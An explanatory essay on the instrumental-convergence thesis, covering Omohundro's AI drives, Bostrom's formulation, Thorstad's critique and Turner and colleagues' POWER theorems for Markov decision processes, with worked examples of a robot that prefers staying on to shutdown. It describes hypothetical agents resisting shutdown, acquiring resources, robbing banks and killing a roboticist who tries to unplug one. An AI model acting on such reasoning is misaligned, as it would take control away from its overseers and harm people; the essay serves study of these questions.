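# Why instrumental convergence has no general proof, and what has been proved for reinforcement-learning agents

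## The claim and what a proof of it would have to show

The *instrumental-convergence thesis* is the claim that a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, lead agents to the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping options open. A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps to achieve something else it values. For example, someone who hopes to open a restaurant and someone who hopes to sail around the world have different final goals, but both have reason to save money and stay healthy.

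Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) took up the thesis because it would let them predict the behavior of machines whose final goals nobody knows. If nearly every goal gives a machine reason to avoid shutdown, its designers can expect it to resist shutdown without first working out what it values. Researchers have proved versions of the thesis for particular mathematical models of an agent, but nobody has proved it for agents in general. Part of the difficulty is that the thesis, as usually worded, does not specify most of what a proof would need.

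### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". He expected such systems to model their own workings and improve themselves. They would also express their goals as an explicit utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score, and guard that function against modification. Finally, they would protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently.

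Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, uses a chess-playing robot as its running example. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it scores any action that leads to shutdown very low and will act to prevent shutdown. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) extends the example by giving the robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has reason to kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because its utility function doesn't penalize murder.

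In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and its most widely used wording. He called some instrumental goals convergent because, for many final goals and in many situations, attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". He concluded that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He preferred not to call these goals drives because the word suggests a psychological urge, which people don't have for filing tax returns even though most file them and doing so serves many of their ends.

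Bostrom lists five instrumental goals. Self-preservation lets an agent keep working towards a goal that lies in the future. "Goal-content integrity" means keeping its present final goals, since a future self with different goals would work towards something else. Cognitive enhancement and technological perfection make the agent better at achieving its goals, and resource acquisition gives it the matter, energy and computing time to do so.

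Bostrom attached exceptions to nearly all of these. Software that can copy itself has little need to preserve any one copy. An agent might change its own goals so that trading partners can trust it, or discard part of them if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it efficiently, or whose rivals have already taken what there was. Bostrom also noted that even an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips might gather resources without limit to keep checking that it had made 32, but only if no other action had a higher expected utility. A proof would have to account for all these conditions.

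### Useful to many goals, pursued by many agents

Bostrom's formulation moves from a claim about what would help agents achieve their goals to a claim about what agents will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates the two. *Goal Realization* is the claim that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad points out that several later authors define instrumental convergence by usefulness alone, and then assume or argue that pursuit follows.

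An agent might not use every available means to get something that would help with many of its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his, so Goal Realization holds for money in his case. He does pursue money in ordinary ways, and hopes for his monthly pay. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and these values outweigh the reason that money's usefulness gives him.

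Omohundro's chess robot reasons from ends to means much as Thorstad does, but it robs the bank because it values only chess, whereas Thorstad values many things. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for this, since a value that weighs against robbery is one way to counteract the drive, and he recommended building such values into machines. Both sides accept that money and continued operation are useful, but they disagree about how often an agent's other values will outweigh that usefulness. Goal Realization does not address this question. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe need a still stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

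### A robot with three states

Most of the theorems use the *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which software learns from numerical rewards for its actions. A simple invented robot can illustrate the parts of an MDP.

The robot is always in one of three *states*: at its Dock, in the Workshop, or Off. An *action* is something it can do in a state. At the Dock it can wait, try the Workshop door, or switch itself off. In the Workshop it can stay or return to the Dock. Once Off, it can do nothing. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next, and the model gives a probability for each. The Workshop door sticks, so trying it gets the robot into the Workshop half the time and otherwise leaves it at the Dock. The result of every other action is certain. The model is called "Markov" because these probabilities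 depend only on the present state and action, not on anything that happened earlier.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and in the theorems it stands for a goal. Suppose that the Dock is worth 0, the Workshop 1 and Off 0.6, so that working is best and being off is a decent second. The robot collects the number for its current state at every step. The *discount rate*, which mathematicians write as γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much later reward counts. Reward one step ahead counts γ times as much as reward now, reward two steps ahead γ² times as much, and so on. The value of a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is therefore

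r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An agent with γ near 1 is far-sighted, and one with γ near 0 cares for little beyond the next step.

A *policy* is a rule saying which action to take in each state. With three choices at the Dock, two in the Workshop and one when Off, the robot has 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 policies. An *optimal policy* is one that earns the most expected reward. To find it from the Dock, start with switching off, which brings 0 now and 0.6 at every later step, for a total of 0.6γ/(1 − γ). Compare the policy of trying the door until it opens and then staying in the Workshop. Call its value V. A robot in the Workshop for good collects 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − γ). After one try at the door the robot is there with probability one half, and otherwise it is back where it began. So

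V = γ × [½ × 1/(1 − γ) + ½ × V], which gives V = 0.5γ / [(1 − γ)(1 − 0.5γ)].

| What the robot does, starting at the Dock | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits at the Dock for ever | 0 | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 5.40 | 0.15 |
| Tries the door, and returns to the Dock after each visit | 3.10 | 0.11 |
| Tries the door, then stays in the Workshop | 8.18 | 0.14 |

Four rows cover the six policies because the choice in the Workshop doesn't affect a robot that never gets there. The far-sighted robot does best by trying the door, while the short-sighted one does best by switching itself off. The two options are equally good at γ = 1/3.

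For the far-sighted robot, staying on is an instrumental goal. Its reward function gives nothing for being on (the Dock is worth 0), but the robot can only reach the Workshop if it is on. If the reward for Off rises from 0.6 to 0.95, then at γ = 0.9 switching off is worth 8.55 and trying the door is still worth 8.18, so the optimal policy is to switch off. Staying on is still the only way to reach the state with the highest reward, but the robot gives it up for something else it values, as in the bank robbery example.

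### What a general proof must fix

The phrase "a wide range of final goals" doesn't specify how to count goals, so a proof needs a definite set of goals and a weight for each. The robot's three simplest reward functions each give 1 to a single state and 0 to the other two. Staying on is optimal for two of them and switching off for the third, so with equal weights staying on has a two-to-one majority. But if the third function deserves nine-tenths of the weight because designers train most robots to shut down readily, the majority favors switching off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the best-known of the theorem papers, compares each reward function with its orbit, meaning all the versions made by reassigning its rewards among the states, and counts every version equally. Turner and colleagues concede that some versions may be more likely in practice,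 since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow instead assumes that an agent's desires are drawn at random.

The environment matters as much as the goal. Suppose the robot's reward is 1 in the Workshop and 0 elsewhere, and a technician restarts it in the Workshop one step after it goes off. At γ = 0.9, trying the door is still worth 8.18, but switching off, which used to be worth nothing to this robot, is now worth 8.10. If the door then opens only two times in five, trying it is worth 7.83, and the robot does best by switching itself off, with the same goal and the same reasoning as before. A general proof would need to specify which environments it covers, and the existing ones cover rather special classes. Turner and colleagues work with finitely many states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and symmetries between the parts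 of the environment that it can move into. Another theorem assumes a world of separate regions, with set rules for how resources in one time step produce resources in the next.

A proof also needs a definition of an agent. Omohundro bases his on an argument about exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles, spending time and money without arriving anywhere better. Omohundro argues that only an agent that acts as if it maximised expected utility (the probability-weighted average of its scores for outcomes) is safe from losses of this general kind, so a self-improving machine has reason to become one. Bostrom thought this reason was weaker than it looks, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that has a policy of not betting, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort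 of correcting them.

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), is also sceptical of the exploitation argument, but he assumes expected-utility maximisation as the standard account of instrumental rationality. Turner and colleagues assume optimal policies, and they note that even policies that outperform humans are rarely optimal in complex environments. If real machines are agents of some other kind, neither set of results applies to them directly.

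A proof must also define the instrumental goal. "Survival" could mean the survival of one particular machine or, for software that copies itself, of anything that carries on the same final goal. Power is harder to define, because too thin a definition makes the thesis trivial. Tarsney quotes Gallow's observation that if power just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, then it is obviously useful. Tarsney replies that elementary results can still be informative, and he defines power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. Turner and colleagues measure it by how well an agent could do, on average, across many reward functions. Thorstad objects that an agent may seek power in their sense to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. A theorem about power in this sense therefore can't show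 that an agent would harm anyone without further information about the agent's actual goals.

Finally, a proof must show that agents will pursue what is useful to their goals, which is the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. The theorems for MDPs assume this step. An agent with an optimal policy does whatever earns the most expected reward, and its reward function contains everything it cares about, including any scruples. Thorstad's refusal to rob the bank would appear in such a model as a low reward for the states that follow a robbery. An agent in the model therefore always does what best serves its own goals, but what most agents do depends on how many of the reward functions counted contain scruples and how strong those scruples are. Even within the model, an action's average usefulness across many goals does not guarantee that most agents will take it. Turner and colleagues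 construct an environment in which the action that leads to more power, by their measure, is optimal for only a minority of goals.

Every theorem in the following sections fixes these five matters by assumption. This is normal in mathematics, and the assumptions are often reasonable, but each theorem applies only where its assumptions hold.

### Where the question stands

Tarsney judged in June 2025 that nobody had yet stated the thesis about power formally in a way that was both general and satisfactory, or argued for it formally at that level of generality. In his view, the theorems from reinforcement learning make a substantial assumption about an agent's final goals, because they suppose that it maximises, or was trained to maximise, a discounted sum of separate rewards at separate times. They also assume a good deal about the situations it faces. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range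 of final goals and situations, so these theorems can give it only limited support. Tarsney still thinks that the thesis is right about something important, and his paper tries to state and prove that part of it.

Turner and colleagues also caution that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. They do expect their main conclusions to generalise beyond optimal policies in finite MDPs, and they think many real environments have the symmetries their theorems need.

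No later paper appears to claim a general proof. A year after Tarsney, Thorstad examined a leading informal argument and the theorems of Turner and colleagues, and concluded that neither establishes the thesis in the form that arguments for catastrophe require. Following Gallow, he expects that any argument strong enough to yield a worrying prediction will need assumptions about how a system is built, what it can learn and the environment that trained it. Researchers in this field have often hoped to predict what machines will do while assuming almost nothing about how they work or what they value. If Thorstad is right, a theorem that held for all agents would be of little use for predicting what any particular agent will do.

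## What "most goals" can mean

No instrumental goal serves every final goal. For example, if the three-state robot values only being Off, it does best to switch itself off. Defenders of the thesis can therefore claim only that staying on serves *most* goals, or a wide range of them.

### Any behavior is optimal for some goal

A reward function that gives every state the same number is another exception, alongside those that favor shutdown. The robot collects the same total whatever it does, so every policy is optimal. Any behavior, from pacing in circles to immediate shutdown, is therefore optimal for at least one reward function. Knowing only that a machine follows an optimal policy for some reward function doesn't rule out anything it might do.

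One could exclude the constant function, which gives a machine no preferences, and count only reward functions that make one policy strictly better than the rest. This rules out some behavior if rewards depend only on states. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that alternates forever between two states when it could stay in either. No reward function over states makes that uniquely best. Nor does any make it uniquely best for the robot to keep trying the Workshop door and returning to the Dock after each visit. If the Dock gives more reward than the Workshop, the robot does better to wait at the Dock, and if the Workshop gives more, it does better to stay there. If they give the same reward, it gains nothing by moving.

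If rewards can also depend on actions, even this limit disappears. For any policy, there is a reward function that gives the agent 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, so the agent can get the maximum reward only by following that policy. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a reward function that gives 1 per twitch.

There are infinitely many possible goals, so simply counting them can't show what most of them favor. Even in the three-state model, infinitely many reward functions favor switching off and infinitely many favor staying on. To define a majority, we have to either sort the goals into finite groups and count within each group, or assign them probabilities.

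### Orbits

Turner and colleagues' theorems use finite sets of goals called *orbits*. An orbit contains every goal that results from reassigning one goal's values among the outcomes, and each reassignment is called a *permutation*. If a goal has five different values for five outcomes, its orbit contains 120 goals. Repeated values make the orbit smaller because exchanging two equal values changes nothing. A goal with the same value for every outcome is alone in its orbit. Every goal belongs to exactly one orbit.

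The claim that option B is better than option A *holds for most goals* if, in every orbit, at least as many goals favor B over A as favor A over B. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, add a multiplier n, which lets them state how large the majority is:

(number of goals in the orbit that favor B) ≥ n × (number of goals in the orbit that favor A), for every orbit.

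With n = 1 this is the original definition. It is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an even split satisfies it and goals that are indifferent between A and B aren't counted. It is stronger in another way, because it has to hold in every orbit, so even a huge majority in one orbit can't make up for a minority in another.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the definition with the arcade game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that a goal values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0. Its orbit has six members:

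| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best for two of these goals and survival for four. The particular numbers don't matter. If death is strictly best for a goal, swapping the values of death and the cherry produces a goal for which the cherry is best, and swapping the values of death and the apple produces one for which the apple is best. Different starting goals never produce the same new goal, so every orbit contains at least twice as many goals that favor survival as goals that favor death. By the definition, survival beats death for most goals with n = 2. With a thousand fruits instead of two, n would be 1,000.

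This argument only requires a way of turning each goal that favors the smaller set of outcomes into several that favor the larger one, so nobody has to calculate what an agent with a given goal would do in a complicated world. Turner and Tadepalli use the same reasoning for agents that don't choose optimally, provided that changing their goals can redirect their choices.

### What counts as one outcome

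In the table, the six goals split three to three between death and the cherry, and also between death and the apple. Most of the goals favor survival because it covers two outcomes and death covers one, so the result depends on how finely the modeler divides the possibilities. If the modeler treated the cherry and the apple as a single outcome, "fruit", every orbit would split evenly between fruit and death.

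Thorstad turns this into an objection with an example he calls Dreamland. In one of Turner and colleagues' environments, an agent can enter a room on its left or right, or shut down for good. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for at least as many goals as entering either room. In the Pac-Man case, if eight Dreamland states replaced the ghost, one of them would be the best outcome for eight-tenths of any orbit of ten different values.

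Thorstad thinks that defenders of the counting argument can respond in two ways. They can accept that most agents would count sheep, in which case designers could make a dangerous machine safe by telling it about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep are much alike and value all the Dreamland states about equally. The second response is more plausible, as Thorstad says. But then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do, and we can't expect agents to avoid shutdown just because it is a single state.

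This objection doesn't refute the theorem, which is about a given list of states. But applying the theorem to a real machine requires a reason to think the machine might value the listed states separately. There often is such a reason for the states a machine could bring about by staying on. For example, a goal might well concern building a bridge but not curing a disease.

### Goals about states and goals about histories

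The majority can disappear if goals are defined over something else. For example, a machine might first either switch itself off or stay on, then make two choices between left and right. If it stays on, the four combinations of left and right lead to four different final states, but if it is off, the choices have no effect and all four combinations lead to the same final state.

Suppose first that the machine's goal assigns a value to each final state, and that the five values are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest value, so switching off is best with probability 1/5. Counting within an orbit gives the same answer, since 24 of the 120 ways to assign five different values to the states give the off-state the highest one.

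Now suppose the goal gives a value to each complete record of actions, and the record includes the labels "left" and "right" even after shutdown. "Off, left, left" and "off, left, right" are then different records, although only the labels differ. Four records begin with switching off and four with staying on, so the chance that switching off is best rises to 1/2, even though the machine and its surroundings haven't changed.

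The result holds in any environment where each action has only one possible outcome, the agent has the same number of action labels available at every step, and its life has a fixed length. The same number of records then begin with each action, so the records that begin with one action can be paired with those that begin with another. Swapping the values within each pair turns every goal that favors the first action into one that favors the second, and vice versa. Every orbit therefore splits evenly between any two opening actions. Instrumental convergence disappears for goals of this kind, because the best behavior for a randomly chosen one is as likely to look like random twitching as anything else.

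Between these cases lie goals about what the machine observes over time. Suppose that a machine that stays on turns a lamp on or off at each of ten steps, while a machine that switches itself off sees nothing but darkness from then on. The chance that switching off is best now depends heavily on what the values attach to:

| What the values attach to | Possibilities after switching off | Possibilities after staying on | Chance that switching off is best |
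|---|---|---|---|
| The final state of machine and lamp | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| The whole sequence of things observed | 1 | 1,024 | 1/1,025 |
| The whole record of actions | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

The tendency to stay on is by far the strongest in the middle row, because a goal over sequences can assign every pattern of light and dark an independent value. A reward function over states assigns only one number to a lit lamp and one to a dark lamp, and these numbers and the discount rate determine the value of every sequence. Most of the theorems in this field concern reward functions over states, so they already assume that goals have a good deal of structure.

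That assumption is disputed. Someone could add to any environment a logger that records every command the machine issues, including commands that no longer have any effect because the machine has lost control of everything else. The log would be part of the state, so the example with two choices would have four final states on each side, instead of one for shutting down and four for staying on. A majority of goals would then no longer favor staying on. But a harmless log seems unlikely to remove a machine's reasons to avoid shutdown.

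The best reply is that an even count over all these new states is wrong. Nearly all the goals it adds depend on what the log contains, which hardly anyone would want a machine to care about. If the count includes only goals that ignore the log, the chance goes back to 1/5. This restriction is reasonable, since most of the jobs people would give a machine are about results, but the majority depends on it. Some goals, such as never telling a lie, are about the agent's own acts, and counting final states is a poor guide to what an agent with such a goal will do.

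### Which goals are more likely

Counting every goal in an orbit equally gives 10-5-0 and 0-5-10 the same weight, although one may be likelier in practice. In the Pac-Man example, the result reverses if each goal that favors death is more than twice as likely as each goal that favors survival. The required ratio grows with n, so with a thousand fruits, each goal that favors death would have to be more than a thousand times as likely.

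One alternative is to give more weight to simple goals. A standard method halves a goal's weight for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that calculates it. If a goal makes switching off best, a program for one of its permuted versions can be the original program plus an instruction to swap certain values. If that instruction takes k bits, the permuted version has at least 1/2ᵏ of the original's weight. Since different originals have different permuted versions, the goals that make staying on best have, in total, at least 1/2ᵏ of the weight of those that make switching off best.

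This shows that a preference for simplicity can't eliminate the goals that favor staying on, but it doesn't show that those goals have a majority. At k = 10 their guaranteed weight is about a thousandth of the other side's, and k could be much larger, because the instruction may need to describe the whole environment to identify which values to exchange. Their true share is probably much higher than the bound, since many of them have short programs of their own. For example, "one point in the Workshop" is no longer than "one point when Off". But program length depends on the programming language, and no general theorem gives either side the majority.

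Another alternative is to count only goals that a designer might actually specify. Designers usually reward a few measurable features, such as points scored or kilograms of grain in a barn, rather than choosing a separate value for each state of the world. Suppose that a farm robot gets *a* points per kilogram of wheat it brings home and *b* points per kilogram of barley. It can fetch a kilogram of either, or stay in its shed and bring home nothing. With weights of 2 and 1, in either order, it does best to go out. With weights of −2 and −1, in either order, it does best to stay in the shed. Gathering grain is therefore optimal for every goal in the first orbit and for none in the second, so neither option is better for most goals in the sense defined above. This robot will gather grain because farmers want grain and choose positive weights, not because of any symmetry among the goals.

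Turner and Tadepalli's definition allows for a restricted set of goals and counts only the members of an orbit that belong to it. Their theorem then also requires that permuting an allowed goal that favors the smaller set of outcomes produce n other allowed goals that favor the larger set. Without this condition, most of the allowed goals can favor the smaller set. In the Pac-Man example, suppose a designer might specify only the two goals that put 10 on death and the one that values death at 5, the cherry at 10 and the apple at 0. Two of these three goals favor death. If the designer might instead specify any goal in the orbit except the two that put 10 on death, all four allowed goals favor survival.

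Turner and colleagues also apply orbits to beliefs about an agent's goal, which makes their result more general but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 percent chance that an agent values only death, a 5 percent chance that it values only the cherry, and a 5 percent chance that it values only the apple. Permuting these probabilities gives two other beliefs, one with 90 percent on the cherry and one with 90 percent on the apple. The agent is more likely to choose survival under two of the three beliefs. But anyone with good evidence for the first belief should expect the agent to choose death, and the other two beliefs give them no reason to change their mind.

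### Permuted goals and actual agents

Thorstad's main objection to the counting argument is that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, and how it would have acted with rearranged values has no influence on it. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. He doesn't think this makes him lucky to be someone who helps, because his values were never likely to be the other way round.

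Thorstad then adds two more crimes. Suppose he could also blackmail the old lady, which he values at −150, or murder her, which he values at −500. There are now 24 ways to assign the four values, and 18 of them make some crime the best option. Yet the chance that he will commit a crime has hardly changed. He makes the same point about an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but it doesn't follow that the agent could easily have had any of those values. That depends on how it learned its values and in what environment, and Turner and colleagues' model includes neither.

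Turner's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which includes the work on Markov decision processes, contains an example of the step that Thorstad objects to. It takes the theorems to suggest that, because most goals conflict with human ones, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". But "most" in the theorems is a count within orbits, and inferring from it what a machine that somebody builds will probably do requires an assumption about which goals machines are likely to end up with.

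Turner and colleagues supply such an assumption when they write that, with no prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor seeking power wherever their conditions hold. On this reading the symmetry expresses ignorance, in that an observer with no reason to think a machine values one outcome more than another should treat all the permuted versions of its goal as equally likely. They grant that designers' intentions are prior information, but add that it may still be hard to pick out the members of an orbit that don't lead to harmful power-seeking.

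Ignorance is a weak basis for a probability here, because somebody must first choose a list of possibilities, and that choice already reflects an opinion about what machines are likely to value. Consider an observer who knows nothing about the machine with two further choices. They will put the chance that it does best to switch off at 1/5 if they spread probability evenly over final states, and at 1/2 if they spread it evenly over records of actions. The same problem arises in Dreamland.

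The point about designers is stronger. Suppose that nine times out of ten, training gives a machine the goal its designers wanted, which makes shutdown best. The rest of the time, it gives the machine a goal picked uniformly at random from the orbit. With four alternatives to shutdown, shutdown is best with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/5 = 0.92. With a million alternatives, the probability is still just over 0.9. Adding alternatives barely changes the overall risk, much as adding crimes to Thorstad's list doesn't make him more dangerous. But it greatly changes the runs that fail. The share of them that still happen to produce a machine for which shutdown is best falls from one in five with four alternatives to almost none with a million.

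The counting argument is therefore most useful as a warning against relying on luck. If designers fail to give a machine the goal they intended, and their errors are spread evenly across possible goals, a machine that can achieve many different outcomes will almost never end up preferring shutdown. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show how often designers will fail, or that their errors will be spread evenly. He expects that a superintelligent agent won't need near-perfect training data or moral learning to conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity.

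That expectation also needs support. Turner answers a similar idea in the dissertation by noting that a machine may know what its designers wanted and still not do it, if its objective is something else. Thorstad's comparison with himself doesn't address this possibility, because he both knows that robbery is wrong and cares that it is. His upbringing explains why his values are not a random draw from their orbit. Whether training will also keep a machine's goals from being a random draw depends on how training works, and counting goals can't settle that.

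## Measuring an agent's power in a Markov decision process

An agent that stays in operation, gathers money or keeps its options open can do more later. Tarsney suggests that many, and perhaps all, of the proposed instrumental goals are forms of power-seeking. To prove anything about power-seeking in a Markov decision process, we need to measure how much power the agent has in each state. Turner and colleagues base their measure on the idea that power is the ability to achieve goals in general. Money gives an agent power and physical restraint takes it away, but how much power something gives depends on circumstances. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), a blog post explaining their paper, Turner notes that banknotes would be little help to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri.

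### From one goal to an average over many

The *optimal value* of the Dock is the value of the three-state robot's best policy starting there, which is 8.18 when γ = 0.9 and the rewards are 0 for the Dock, 1 for the Workshop and 0.6 for Off. If the rewards were instead 1 for Off and 0 for the other two states, the best policy would be to switch off, and the optimal value of the Dock would be 9.

Turner and colleagues average a state's optimal value over many reward functions. In their simplest case, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The average is how well an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal would expect an optimal agent to do from that state. The agent does know its goal, because the calculation finds the best policy for each reward function before averaging. If the agent had to pick a policy before learning its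 rewards, it would expect 1/2 per step whatever it picked, so every state would have the same expected value.

This average needs two corrections before it can serve as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the present state, which the agent collects whatever it does, so Turner and colleagues subtract that reward. The average also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The remaining rewards have weights of γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), or 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average of the rewards, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. The full formula is

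POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

Here s is the present state, R is a reward function, R(s) is the reward it gives s, and V*(s, γ, R) is the optimal value of s for R. The capitals in POWER distinguish the measure from the ordinary word. For the robot's first reward function, the present reward is 0, so the result is (8.18 − 0) × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.91. This is less than the Workshop's reward of 1 only because the robot loses time at the door. POWER is the average of these results over all the reward functions.

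With uniform rewards, the lowest possible POWER is 1/2, the average reward, which is what an agent with no choices gets. A switched-off machine therefore has a POWER of 1/2, although it has no power in the ordinary sense. In an environment with N states, the highest possible POWER is N/(N + 1). An agent reaches this maximum only if it can move to any state in one step and can stay in any state.

The measure also depends on which reward functions go into the average. If all of them gave Off a reward of 1 and every other state less, Off would have a POWER of 1 and no state could have more.

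### Three regions compared

Turner and colleagues calculate POWER in three regions of a small environment where each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A simple layout for each region reproduces their values. The first region is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Its reward is 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2 at every discount rate.

In the second region, the agent can move to either of two rooms and stay there. It will choose the room with the higher reward. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of the starting point is 2/3. (The highest of three is 3/4 on average, and the highest of n is n/(n + 1).)

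In the third region, the agent starts in a corridor between two rooms and has to come back to the corridor after each visit. It is in the better room on its first, third and fifth steps and so on, for an average reward of 2/3. On the steps in between it is in the corridor, for an average of 1/2. Each corridor step counts γ times as much as the room step before it, so the weighted average is

POWER(corridor, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ).

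| Where the agent starts | POWER at γ = 0.1 | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Corridor with two rooms to visit | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Two rooms to stay in | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The corridor's POWER falls as the agent becomes more far-sighted, because the steps it can't control count for more. In other environments, POWER rises. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can eat candy forever, or wait a step and then choose between chocolate and a hug. When the agent is very short-sighted, its POWER is near 2/3, because it is only choosing between the candy and the waiting state. This rises to nearly 3/4 when the agent is very far-sighted, because it is then choosing among three final states.

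Delay also reduces POWER. If an agent has to wait one step before it reaches a state with a POWER of 2/3, then at γ = 0.9 its present POWER is 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.65. If an agent can move between two states in one step each way, the two states' POWER differs by less than (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A far-sighted agent therefore can't gain or lose much POWER by a move it can immediately undo.

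Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with higher POWER on average. The definition compares two actions at one moment, for one discount rate γ. Turner imagines a clown who steals millions from organized crime and then burns the money. The clown gained POWER by stealing the money and lost it by burning it, so there is no single answer to whether the clown sought power. Turner also describes two roommates who agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year. The first roommate gains POWER at a low γ, and the second gains it at a high γ.

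John Wentworth, who reviewed the blog post, thought the definition basically correct but objected that it doesn't explain where power comes from. An ordinary MDP treats the whole world as a single state, with no separate parts that an agent could own or compete for. In a real-time strategy game, by contrast, long-run control depends mainly on a few stocks of resources. Turner agreed. If two states differ only in whether the agent has money, POWER can show that the agent is better placed with it, but no part of the formula represents a resource. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody could calculate POWER exactly for a realistic environment.

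### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) survey work on empowerment, an older measure of control that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. They begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out how a corkscrew might affect the rest of their lives. Empowerment is meant to capture the value of being prepared. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions could carry to its own sensors some number of steps later. If each action has only one possible outcome, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach, so an agent that can reach eight has three bits of empowerment. An agent whose actions have no effect it can sense has none, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death.

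Empowerment requires choosing how many steps to look ahead, but it doesn't involve rewards or goals. In the corridor, the agent could be in either of two rooms after one step, so it has one bit of empowerment. After two steps it must be back in the corridor, so it has none. The value keeps alternating as we look further ahead. Turner and colleagues object to empowerment partly because of an environment with this kind of alternation. POWER avoids this problem in the corridor, where its value approaches 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1.

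A second example compares two environments in which an agent passes through an intermediate state to a final one. In the first environment, the agent can fully determine either the intermediate state or the final state, but not both. In the second, it can choose the two independently. Empowerment is the same in both environments at every horizon, because it measures the agent's control over the state at a single time step. Suppose one intermediate state and one final state are each worth 1 and all other states are worth 0. The agent in the second environment can collect both rewards, while the agent in the first may have to give one up. POWER is higher in the second environment because it depends on the whole sequence of rewards.

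Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the information carried to whole sequences of states might fix the problems with empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare a sequence-based version of empowerment with a measure built from the probability that a person would attain each of several goals if they pursued it. They prove that a high score on the goal-based measure guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee a high goal-based score. An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment may therefore give them a lot of influence over things that are irrelevant to all their possible goals. In simulations of random one-step environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

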